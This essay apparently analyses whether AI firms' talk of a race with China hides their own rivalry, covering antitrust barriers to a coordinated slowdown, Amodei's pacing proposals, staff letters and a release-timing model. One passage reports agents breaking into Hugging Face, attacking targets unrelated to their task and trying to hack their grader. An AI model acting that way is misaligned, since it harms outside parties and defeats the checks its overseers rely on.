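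Six days later, Doctorow (2026) offered an explanation in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*. AI companies spend billions on chips and data centers and hope to earn the money back from subscriptions, but customers can easily switch chatbots. At a trade show, Doctorow asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could switch with a click. Because a rival will soon release something better, a company that finishes an expensive model has to start on the next one before it has recovered its costs. Doctorow calls this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

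The companies could escape by agreeing to stop competing, but Doctorow says such a pact would violate antitrust law. He adds that customers could still switch to Chinese open-weight models, which he estimates are only four months behind and which customers can run on their own computers. A frightening story about superintelligence could help with both problems if it persuaded the government to permit the pact and keep the Chinese models out.

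This explains why rivals might welcome a truce, and the point about switching costs is sound. The claim that the companies lose money on every new customer is more doubtful, since Anthropic has reported two profitable quarters in a row, though Doctorow rejects the accounting behind such reports of profit. Anthropic's proposing the truce is also a little odd. A company that is taking customers from its rivals needs a truce less than they do, unless it wants to stop competing while it leads.

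If Doctorow is right, the companies will seek protection from Chinese models as well as permission to cooperate. Anthropic's requests on chips and distillation fit this account. The summer's dispute over open models fits less well, because much of Silicon Valley opposed restricting them.

### Karpf on good intentions

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is kinder about Amodei's motives. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes and agrees with him that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Karpf also observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

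Karpf therefore doubts that anyone can rely on a company's conscience and its commercial interest to stay aligned. In Karpf's view, everything Amodei proposed in September benefits Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise any proposal that becomes inconvenient. One proposal was to give outside evaluators desks in each lab and access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there. Evaluators invited by a lab would earn far less than its engineers and would eventually apply for jobs at the lab. If the lab's backers paid them as much as the engineers, they wouldn't be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

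Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block a release. The point about enforcement is stronger. If even an honest executive will give way under commercial pressure, the public needs binding rules whether or not executives mean what they say.

### Why rivals may need permission to slow down

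Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may slow down by itself, but if competitors agree to slow down together, their customers can argue that the agreement deprived them of better products. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

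A worried developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter them. A related article in the legal publication Lawfare added that the perception of antitrust risk alone can deter a cautious company. It suggested that Congress create safe harbors, perhaps modeled on an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

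An agreement on how fast to develop AI is harder to defend under antitrust law than joint testing because it directly delays what the companies sell. In 2026, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

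Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman promised the same day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. The next day Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

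On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from these public statements. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims include people who pay for the companies' products. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and a good motive generally doesn't excuse an illegal agreement.

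### Is the exemption a ruse?

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that established companies are building defenses against newer ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety regulation and relief from antitrust law at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

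Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The charge is persuasive only if rivals can do the necessary safety work under existing law. Some antitrust specialists think they largely can. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes give the companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. One route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a plan before companies carry it out. ProMarket recommended this for the companies working on cyberdefense with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to keep the group from becoming a front for a cartel.

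In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts, whom it quotes anonymously. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, but most thought agency guidance would help. One said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred that the government regulate AI directly, before harm occurs. That would remove much of the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make a pact with each other.

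One expert raised a 1978 Supreme Court case that helps the companies' side of the argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defense. The expert took this to mean that agencies arguably can't excuse an agreement that harms competition on the grounds that it makes people safer.

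Calling a broad exemption a "ruse" is fair if the companies only want to share warnings and test models together. It is less fair if they want to agree on how fast to develop AI, since that carries real legal risk. A business review letter wouldn't remove that risk, because it covers only the Justice Department's current intentions and doesn't stop customers from suing.

Skeptics can also point out that the industry has given different reasons for wanting weaker antitrust law. In 2021 lobbyists warned that strict antitrust law would help China by weakening American companies. In 2026 companies wanted relief from antitrust law so that they could slow down, which by the earlier reasoning might also help China. But the two requests came from mostly different companies. Of the four defendants in the 2026 lawsuit, only Google was among the prominent members of the group that lobbied in 2021.

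### Motive and truth

None of this shows that the warnings about China are false. Who benefits when Americans worry about China has no bearing on how close Chinese labs are to American ones, or on what Beijing would do with better models. A company's financial interest is a reason to give its unsupported claims less weight, but not to ignore evidence that others can check, such as benchmark scores or the number of chips a factory produces.

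A financial interest also doesn't show that the speaker is insincere. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invested in chips, data centers and energy companies. Critics see the fund as a motive for spreading alarm, but someone who believed the essay would make the same investments. The bet was also risky, as the $45 billion fund's collapse in July 2026 showed.

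Some AI developers' positions on China cost them money. Anthropic lost paying customers when it voluntarily barred companies with Chinese owners. Amodei has also campaigned against chip sales to China that other American companies wanted. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes him telling an Axios event that they were "mortgaging our future as a country".

Anthropic gets something in return for its costs. Its ban makes it harder for Chinese labs to distill Claude, and chip controls leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have kept the customers and blocked only the labs that were copying it.

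Many officials also reached these views without much help from AI developers. The Biden administration imposed its first broad chip controls, which hurt Nvidia, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Axios reporters later found that officials brought every background conversation about AI back to China. An academic review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, concludes that the framing comes largely from government figures and policy commentators who consider AI vital to national security, though it also reports critics' complaints about commercial interests.

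Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if that is right, many of those actors work for the government or for think tanks, though they aren't wholly independent of the industry. After the national commission on AI closed, Eric Schmidt and its executive director continued its work at a privately funded organization with the same goals.

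### How to tell belief from tactics

Private statements are better evidence than public ones, provided the speaker isn't asking for anything. The 2017 pitch was private, but the speaker was asking for something. The consumers' lawsuit could eventually produce better evidence. It contains no internal documents so far, but if a judge lets it proceed, the companies may have to hand over messages in which executives discuss their rivals and explain why they wanted to slow down.

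It would also help to know what would change a company's mind. A company that sincerely fears China is about to catch up should worry less if Chinese labs fall two years behind. If it kept asking for the same tax credits and protection from state laws, those requests never depended on China. Amodei has at least made his argument easy to test by tying it to powerful AI arriving within a few years, while claims that America must "win" have no date.

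A third sign is whether a company asks for rules that would protect the country from China at the company's own expense. Mandatory security standards for model weights, for example, would make Chinese theft harder but cost the labs money and slow their researchers. A company is probably using the threat as a tactic if it mentions China when it wants permission to use copyrighted books but not when someone proposes such standards.

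Anthropic's plan to sell shares will provide another test. A company that goes public in the United States has to describe its competitors and main risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. If Chinese labs are as prominent in that description as they are in Anthropic's policy papers, that will be good evidence that the company means what it tells the US government.

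## Whether the China framing displaces analysis of the companies' own rivalry

A company can sincerely fear China and still omit its American rivals from what it tells the government. Officials who relied on its account would learn that developers are rushing because of China, and might never ask whether OpenAI is rushing because of Anthropic. Readers can check for this omission in what the companies have published, without guessing at their motives.

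### Space, cause and remedy

The simplest check is how much of a text deals with the race between the two countries and how much with the race between companies. A second is which race the writer blames, if the text explains why developers might rush or skip safety tests. A third is whose conduct the proposals would change. Limits on chip sales change what Chinese labs can do, while mandatory testing changes what American labs do.

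The amount of space a writer gives to each race is easy to measure, but it is weaker evidence of displacement than the causes and remedies the writer proposes. A paper on chip exports should be mostly about China, and a request for faster power plant permits need not explain how OpenAI and Anthropic affect each other. Displacement is a fair criticism only when the company race clearly bears on the writer's subject, such as why a lab might release a model too early, and the writer discusses only China.

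Even a text that does badly on all three may not mislead its readers, since senators can read about OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic in newspapers. Evidence of how officials use the companies' account is separate, and there is less of it.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI was writing about a race between AI companies years before it released ChatGPT. In its 2018 Charter, it worried that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

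The Charter names no country. It bases help for a rival on the rival's values and caution, and it describes the race itself as the danger, regardless of who is in it. This is about as far from the China framing as developers' writing gets, although Sam Altman had used the claim of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in a pitch to intelligence officials the year before.

The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to race, because it said that advocacy on policy and safety wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". It also let OpenAI decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. If he was right, Anthropic was arguably close to meeting the Charter's typical condition for helping a rival, but OpenAI went on competing with it.

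That April, Altman (2026) set out a newer statement of OpenAI's principles in *Our principles*. According to Kashmir Reader's *Sam Altman has five new principles for OpenAI* (2026), the statement quietly buried some of the company's oldest commitments. OpenAI was by then worth over $800 billion and competing hard against rivals it had once promised to help. It had not openly withdrawn that promise, since the Charter was still on its website in June.

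### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei has described the race between companies to a foreign policy audience. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he recalled that shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure that the model was safe, or that it wanted to "kick off a race". He said the delay had real commercial consequences. His account assumes that one American company's product can make the others rush.

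Anthropic's general answer to this problem is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract good researchers, which gives competitors a reason to copy the practices, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders supervise the industry.

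His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it. He also rejects a common interpretation of the phrase, that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version.

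Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which can pull the others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". By this account, Anthropic's own success makes its rivals go faster. He doesn't estimate how large this effect is compared with the benefit of the safety practices that rivals have copied. The hiring story isn't enough to make one, because Amodei knows what he told the candidates but knows much less about why other companies changed their policies.

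Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so encourages its competitors to do both. He thinks this is a bad bargain. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters in recruiting.

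Mowshowitz's better point builds on a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If it works nearly as well from second place, Anthropic could get most of the benefit without speeding up the field by leading it. Amodei believes it works noticeably less well, and the choice between their positions depends on how much less. Meanwhile, Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning, and he calls the present arrangement an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash".

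### The pacing essays

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought setting a good example was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can worsen the risks of losing control of AI, of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of economic disruption.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including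 at Anthropic.

Neither reason has anything to do with China. Amodei told every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies can keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are a "gold mine" for such research, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

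His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
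3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's list puts companies before Beijing. He wrote that the steps needn't happen strictly in order, but he clearly thought American developers could begin without waiting for a treaty. He would still slow them only as much as their lead over China allows.

The other companies' replies didn't mention China either. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and pointed to DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Mok doesn't doubt that the leaders are worried, but warns against overlooking their competitive,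 financial and political interests (*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, 2026).

Amodei describes American companies differently when he turns to China. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Elsewhere in the essay, American agents have just attacked another American company, and commercial incentives threaten a race to the bottom. The two descriptions seem incompatible. Perhaps he meant that American companies would be careful once they had adopted his plan, but as written, the comparison with China makes the rivals he warns about look united and responsible.

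The November essay goes further on domestic law. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements:

- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a way of pacing the frontier.

All of these would bind American developers. He also opposes broad federal preemption, which OpenAI requested in 2025, and wants companies to stay liable for the harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law, including delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

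Alongside these proposals, he still asks Congress to restrain China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports for that purpose. In Anthropic's earlier papers, the China measures did not come with a program for the companies.

On the same day, November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Like Amodei's plan, theirs deals directly with what rival companies do. Unlike the Charter, under which OpenAI would have dropped out of the race to help a rival, the new proposal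 would have all the rivals stay in and accept the same limits.

### What employees say

People who work at the companies have tended to describe the race between companies more bluntly than their employers do. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI after four years. In January 2025, when the American debate over AI was mostly about DeepSeek, he publicly called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble", as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune.

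Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post that Mok reproduces. Coxon accused both companies of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. In a second post, Coxon denied that the talk of extinction was a marketing stunt and claimed that, if anything, executives tone down their fears for the press.

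Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and conceded that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence but said it was trying its best. The reply didn't address the charge of racing. The exchange is good evidence that people inside the companies really have this fear, but weaker evidence about its cause, since Coxon is one person and was explaining a decision to leave.

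A much larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, had issued a joint statement in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI research may soon become largely automatic and that society may need the option of buying time. The signatories write that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

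The statement gives equal weight to the race between companies and the race between countries as causes. But it proposes an international remedy and doesn't ask Washington to address competition among American companies in particular, perhaps because the signatories wanted something that rivals could all sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admires the statement's careful wording, noting that the signatories asked only for preparations and not for a slowdown now. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

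The share of staff who signed the statement varied by company. In a count Mowshowitz quoted the day after it appeared, 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or 9.8% of the staff listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Musk's company was missing.

Signatories disagreed about which race mattered most. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition favors the company or country that goes fastest and takes the biggest risks. He wanted to start at home by making companies disclose more about how they train their models and use them internally. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote only of international pressure and feared a race to the bottom that no nation would win. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted that antitrust law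 would make a slowdown difficult. He added that he now rather wished big improvements in training were harder to find, though he used to wish they were easier.

### Three documents compared

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic's *2028* paper and Amodei's September essay are useful to compare because all three are prominent statements on AI policy and they span 18 months.

| Document | Space | Cause of haste | Whose conduct would change |
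|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | China comes up in every proposal | China's effort to overtake the United States, given as a reason to go faster | Mainly the US government's |
| Anthropic's *2028* paper, May 2026 | Nearly all on China | Chinese labs close behind American ones | Mainly Chinese labs' and their suppliers' |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Its plan starts with the companies and ends with other governments | Commercial incentives, and AI that speeds up AI research | American developers', then other governments' |

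OpenAI's submission treats speed as something the country needs more of. None of its five requests would restrain competition between American developers. The closest is its offer of voluntary testing in return for protection from state rules. The China framing dominates the text, but the submission is hardly about haste and does not address why the industry might be moving too fast. The missing analysis of the companies' own rivalry is therefore closer to an omission than to displacement.

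Anthropic's paper is a harder case because it discusses haste, but it still presents American companies mostly as a group. Anthropic mentions OpenAI and Google as fellow critics of Chinese distillation, and it praises the chipmakers of several democracies for their innovation. It expects competition on four fronts, all of them between countries. One of its requests would change how American labs treat each other by making it easier for them to share information, but the purpose is to protect them all from distillation.

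In the September essay, Amodei blames commercial incentives, and the first conduct he proposes to change is Anthropic's own. The essay therefore addresses the companies' role in both the cause and the remedy well, except in the sentence about what American companies are "carefully preventing".

Amodei, who wrote that essay, runs Anthropic, which had published the *2028* paper four months earlier. This counts against the idea that a developer describes competition the same way everywhere. The summer's events may have changed Amodei's mind, as he says they did. But Anthropic had been writing about the race to the top for years, so it knew about the race between companies well before July. *2028*, a paper on China meant for the policymakers who decide on export controls, left that race out.

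Three documents can't show how common any of this is, particularly when each is well known partly because it makes a strong argument. Transformer's count of the references to China in OpenAI's submission is useful, but it measures only how much space China gets. A better study would cover everything a developer published over several years. Readers who didn't know the hypothesis would record who is blamed for haste and whose behavior each proposal would change.

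### The passage on neck-and-neck competition

The *2028* paper's paragraph about a close race most clearly supports the claim that the China framing displaces analysis of the companies' own rivalry. Anthropic argues that in such a race, companies in both countries would probably face "more pressure" to rush to release new models without enough safety work, and governments might be too afraid of falling behind to regulate.

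The point about governments applies to the national race rather than the companies' rivalry, because Congress isn't afraid of falling behind Anthropic. It may well be afraid of falling behind China, and lobbyists have encouraged that fear since at least 2018.

Anthropic mentions only a Chinese competitor when it explains why an American lab might release a model before it is ready. But a lab also has to consider what its customers will do if another American company releases a better model next week. Amodei knows this, since he says he held back Claude in 2022 partly to avoid starting such a race.

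Anthropic's phrase "more pressure" can fairly be read as allowing for pressure that already existed. But the rest of the paper does not describe that pressure, and its plan for making companies more careful depends on removing the pressure from China.

In the paper's optimistic scenario, American models are far ahead of China's, and the few labs leading the field are all based in the United States. Anthropic says this gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it doesn't say how those labs would treat each other. If each is still a few weeks ahead of the next, they may be in as much of a hurry as before.

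Anthropic could have fixed the problem by briefly adding that American labs also put pressure on each other, and that a lead over China would help only if domestic rules kept them from using it up in their own race. Amodei called for some such rules a month later, when he proposed mandatory outside testing. An official would have found most of this argument by reading both texts, but would have concluded from the one on China alone that chip controls were enough on their own.

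A similar shift happened in Amodei's 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. Jordan Schneider reminded him that the AI safety community, Amodei included, had warned for years about racing, and asked how he had come to support export controls. Amodei said he was still worried about a race, and then described one between the United States and China. He had just estimated that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. By that count, any American lab had more rivals at home than in China. But Schneider had asked about export controls, so an answer about China was reasonable.

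Amodei narrowed his subject without misleading anyone in the essay on DeepSeek that he published around the same time. He told readers at the start that he wouldn't discuss whether DeepSeek threatened American companies like Anthropic, and would consider only what its success meant for export controls. The *2028* paper has no such notice about haste.

### Companies that say less about China

If the China framing displaces analysis of the race between companies, developers who rarely use it should say more about their rivals. Google is the best test case.

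In September 2026 *The Guardian* published a report on American AI companies and China, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026). A Chinese summary, 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), says the report called Amodei the loudest advocate of a hard line on China. According to the summary, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg saw the contest more in business and economic terms, Jensen Huang supported the use of Chinese models, and Hassabis very rarely spoke about China in public. The Chinese site is obviously slanted, since it calls the American story absurd and China's approach rational, but its ranking of the executives fits what they have written elsewhere. For example, Altman's 2025 Senate statement and Google's submission on the AI Action Plan contained little or nothing about China.

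Google didn't use the extra room in its submission to discuss how its rivalry with OpenAI affects safety. The closest it came to discussing the race between companies was a complaint about other suppliers' licensing practices. So a company can leave its own rivalry out of a policy document even without the China framing, which is evidence against the strong form of the displacement claim, that the framing causes the omission. But this is only one comparison, and Google may have had its own reasons for not discussing the rivalry.

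The comparison also suggests that Anthropic is unusual in talking a great deal about both races. According to the Chinese site's summary of the *Guardian* report, experts complained that by calling for strict chip controls and safety rules together, Anthropic ties AI safety to economic competition when people could discuss them separately. This is a different problem from displacement. A senator who wants mandatory testing but doubts the case against selling chips to China may find it hard to support Anthropic's safety rules without seeming to accept its chip controls.

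### Other reasons for silence

The simplest explanation for the 2025 submissions' silence about rivalry between American companies is that the Trump administration didn't ask about it. The administration asked how to keep America dominant in AI, and companies had little to gain by raising another subject. This explains OpenAI's submission well, and also Google's silence about its rivals. It explains much less about the *2028* paper, because Anthropic chose the topic and could have added a section on American labs.

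Legal caution may also explain the focus on China. When executives write about how fast their competitors should move, plaintiffs may cite the text as evidence of an agreement, as consumers did when they sued four developers in September 2026. A careful lawyer might therefore prefer a paper about China, since no one would suspect Anthropic of colluding with DeepSeek.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but a company can describe the pressure it is under without agreeing to anything. OpenAI did so in its Charter, and Amodei did so in September even though the legal risk was apparent. Legal caution could explain why a company doesn't propose a joint slowdown, but it doesn't really explain why Anthropic left out the pressure from other American companies in a paragraph about pressure.

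A better defense is that the race with China requires more persuasion than the race among American companies. Amodei has long argued that Congress can bind every American developer with one law, while no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments. Someone who believes this has good reason to write more about China because it is the harder problem, which accounts for the space it gets in Anthropic's work. The defense is weaker because Congress has not passed such a law.

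### The answer from Washington

Events in the week after Amodei's September essay tested the argument that the China framing displaces analysis of the companies' own rivalry. The most prominent people in the industry had just said that AI was moving too fast, and Amodei had blamed commercial incentives. Coxon's post accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing had 172 million views, so officials almost certainly knew about the race between the companies.

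When reporters asked President Trump about AI's risks to cybersecurity, public safety and humanity's future, he rejected a slowdown, citing competition with China, according to 观察者网. He said America was ahead and whoever won the AI race would win. *The Guardian* observed that the industry had been making this argument for years.

The best evidence that the China framing can displace discussion of the companies' own rivalry comes more from the president's answer than from the companies' writing. He kept using the developers' old account after they had changed it. This doesn't prove that he learned it from them, since he had his own reasons to want America ahead.

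The administration's response was also less uniform than the president's remark suggested. Amodei reported in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. These recommendations were aimed at American companies, though the government still described the contest as one with China.

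## Which competitor sets the pace of American companies

When President Trump rejected a slowdown because of China, he was thinking about which country would win. A company deciding when to release a model has a narrower concern, which is what its customers will do while they wait. Customers can switch only to a model that is already available, so the release date should depend mostly on which rival will be first to offer one just as good. If that rival is usually American, competition among companies explains more of the industry's haste than competition between countries does.

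This argument covers release dates and the testing before them, but it applies less well to long-term decisions. A chief executive who orders chips for 2029 may well be thinking about what Beijing could do with powerful AI by then.

### An example with three labs

Suppose Lab A, the leader, has just finished a model. Lab B, also American, will release an equally good one in a month, and Lab C, in China, will do so in seven months. Lab A can release now or keep testing. The first month of testing saves it an expected $90 million by preventing failures and lawsuits, the second saves $75 million, and each later month saves $15 million less than the one before. Waiting costs $25 million a month in postponed sales until a rival releases an equally good model, and $100 million a month after that, because customers start to leave.

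The figures are invented. The result depends on two assumptions behind them, that testing brings diminishing returns and that a company loses a lot by waiting once a rival catches up.

Lab A should keep testing for as long as another month of testing saves more than it costs. The first month saves $90 million and costs $25 million. The second would save $75 million but cost $100 million, because Lab B will have released its model by then. Lab A therefore releases its model after one month. The table shows what happens if its rivals' plans change.

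| Change | Lab A's best release date |
|---|---|
| None | After 1 month |
| Lab C needs only four months | After 1 month |
| Lab C shuts down | After 1 month |
| Lab B needs three months | After 3 months |
| Lab B shuts down | After 5 months |
| Lab B shuts down and Lab C needs only four months | After 4 months |

With Lab B in the market, none of the changes to Lab C in the table affect how long Lab A tests. Even without Lab B, Lab A would stop testing after five months because more testing would no longer be worth the delay, and Lab C would still be two months away.

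A Chinese follower can affect when Lab A releases its model if it gets close enough. If Lab C were two weeks behind, it would be the nearest rival, and Lab A would release in two weeks. A more distant follower can also affect the release date if it sells a weaker model so cheaply that Lab A's existing customers switch to it. Lab A's new model would have kept those customers, so the cost of waiting to release it might rise from $25 million to $50 million a month. Without Lab B, Lab A would then test for three months instead of five. With Lab B a month away, Lab A would still release after one month unless the cheap model raised that monthly cost above $90 million.

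Real labs don't know each other's release dates. A leader who thinks Lab B might release tomorrow will test for less than a month, and Lab B has the same worry about the leader. The example also counts only money, while some executives would consider it far worse to be overtaken by a Chinese lab than by an American one. But even an executive who feared only Lab C would have no reason to release this model before the seventh month.

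### How far behind Chinese labs are

The seven-month lag in the example is a real average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so success on hard tests counts for more. It can then check how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

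The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method, borrowed from the design of school exams, in which a model's probability of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. In April 2026, CAISI used it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task (CAISI, 2026).

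The table also uses two other sources. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary Epoch score for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from early results.

| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models up to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
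| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and closed models, narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

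Two of Epoch's rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but most of the best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The UK institute found a smaller gap than in 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

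Estimates of the gap differ partly because of the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In three mathematics contests, V4 Pro got 96% or 97%, within a few points of GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI had built, it got 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw any results, and DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for the unpublished one.

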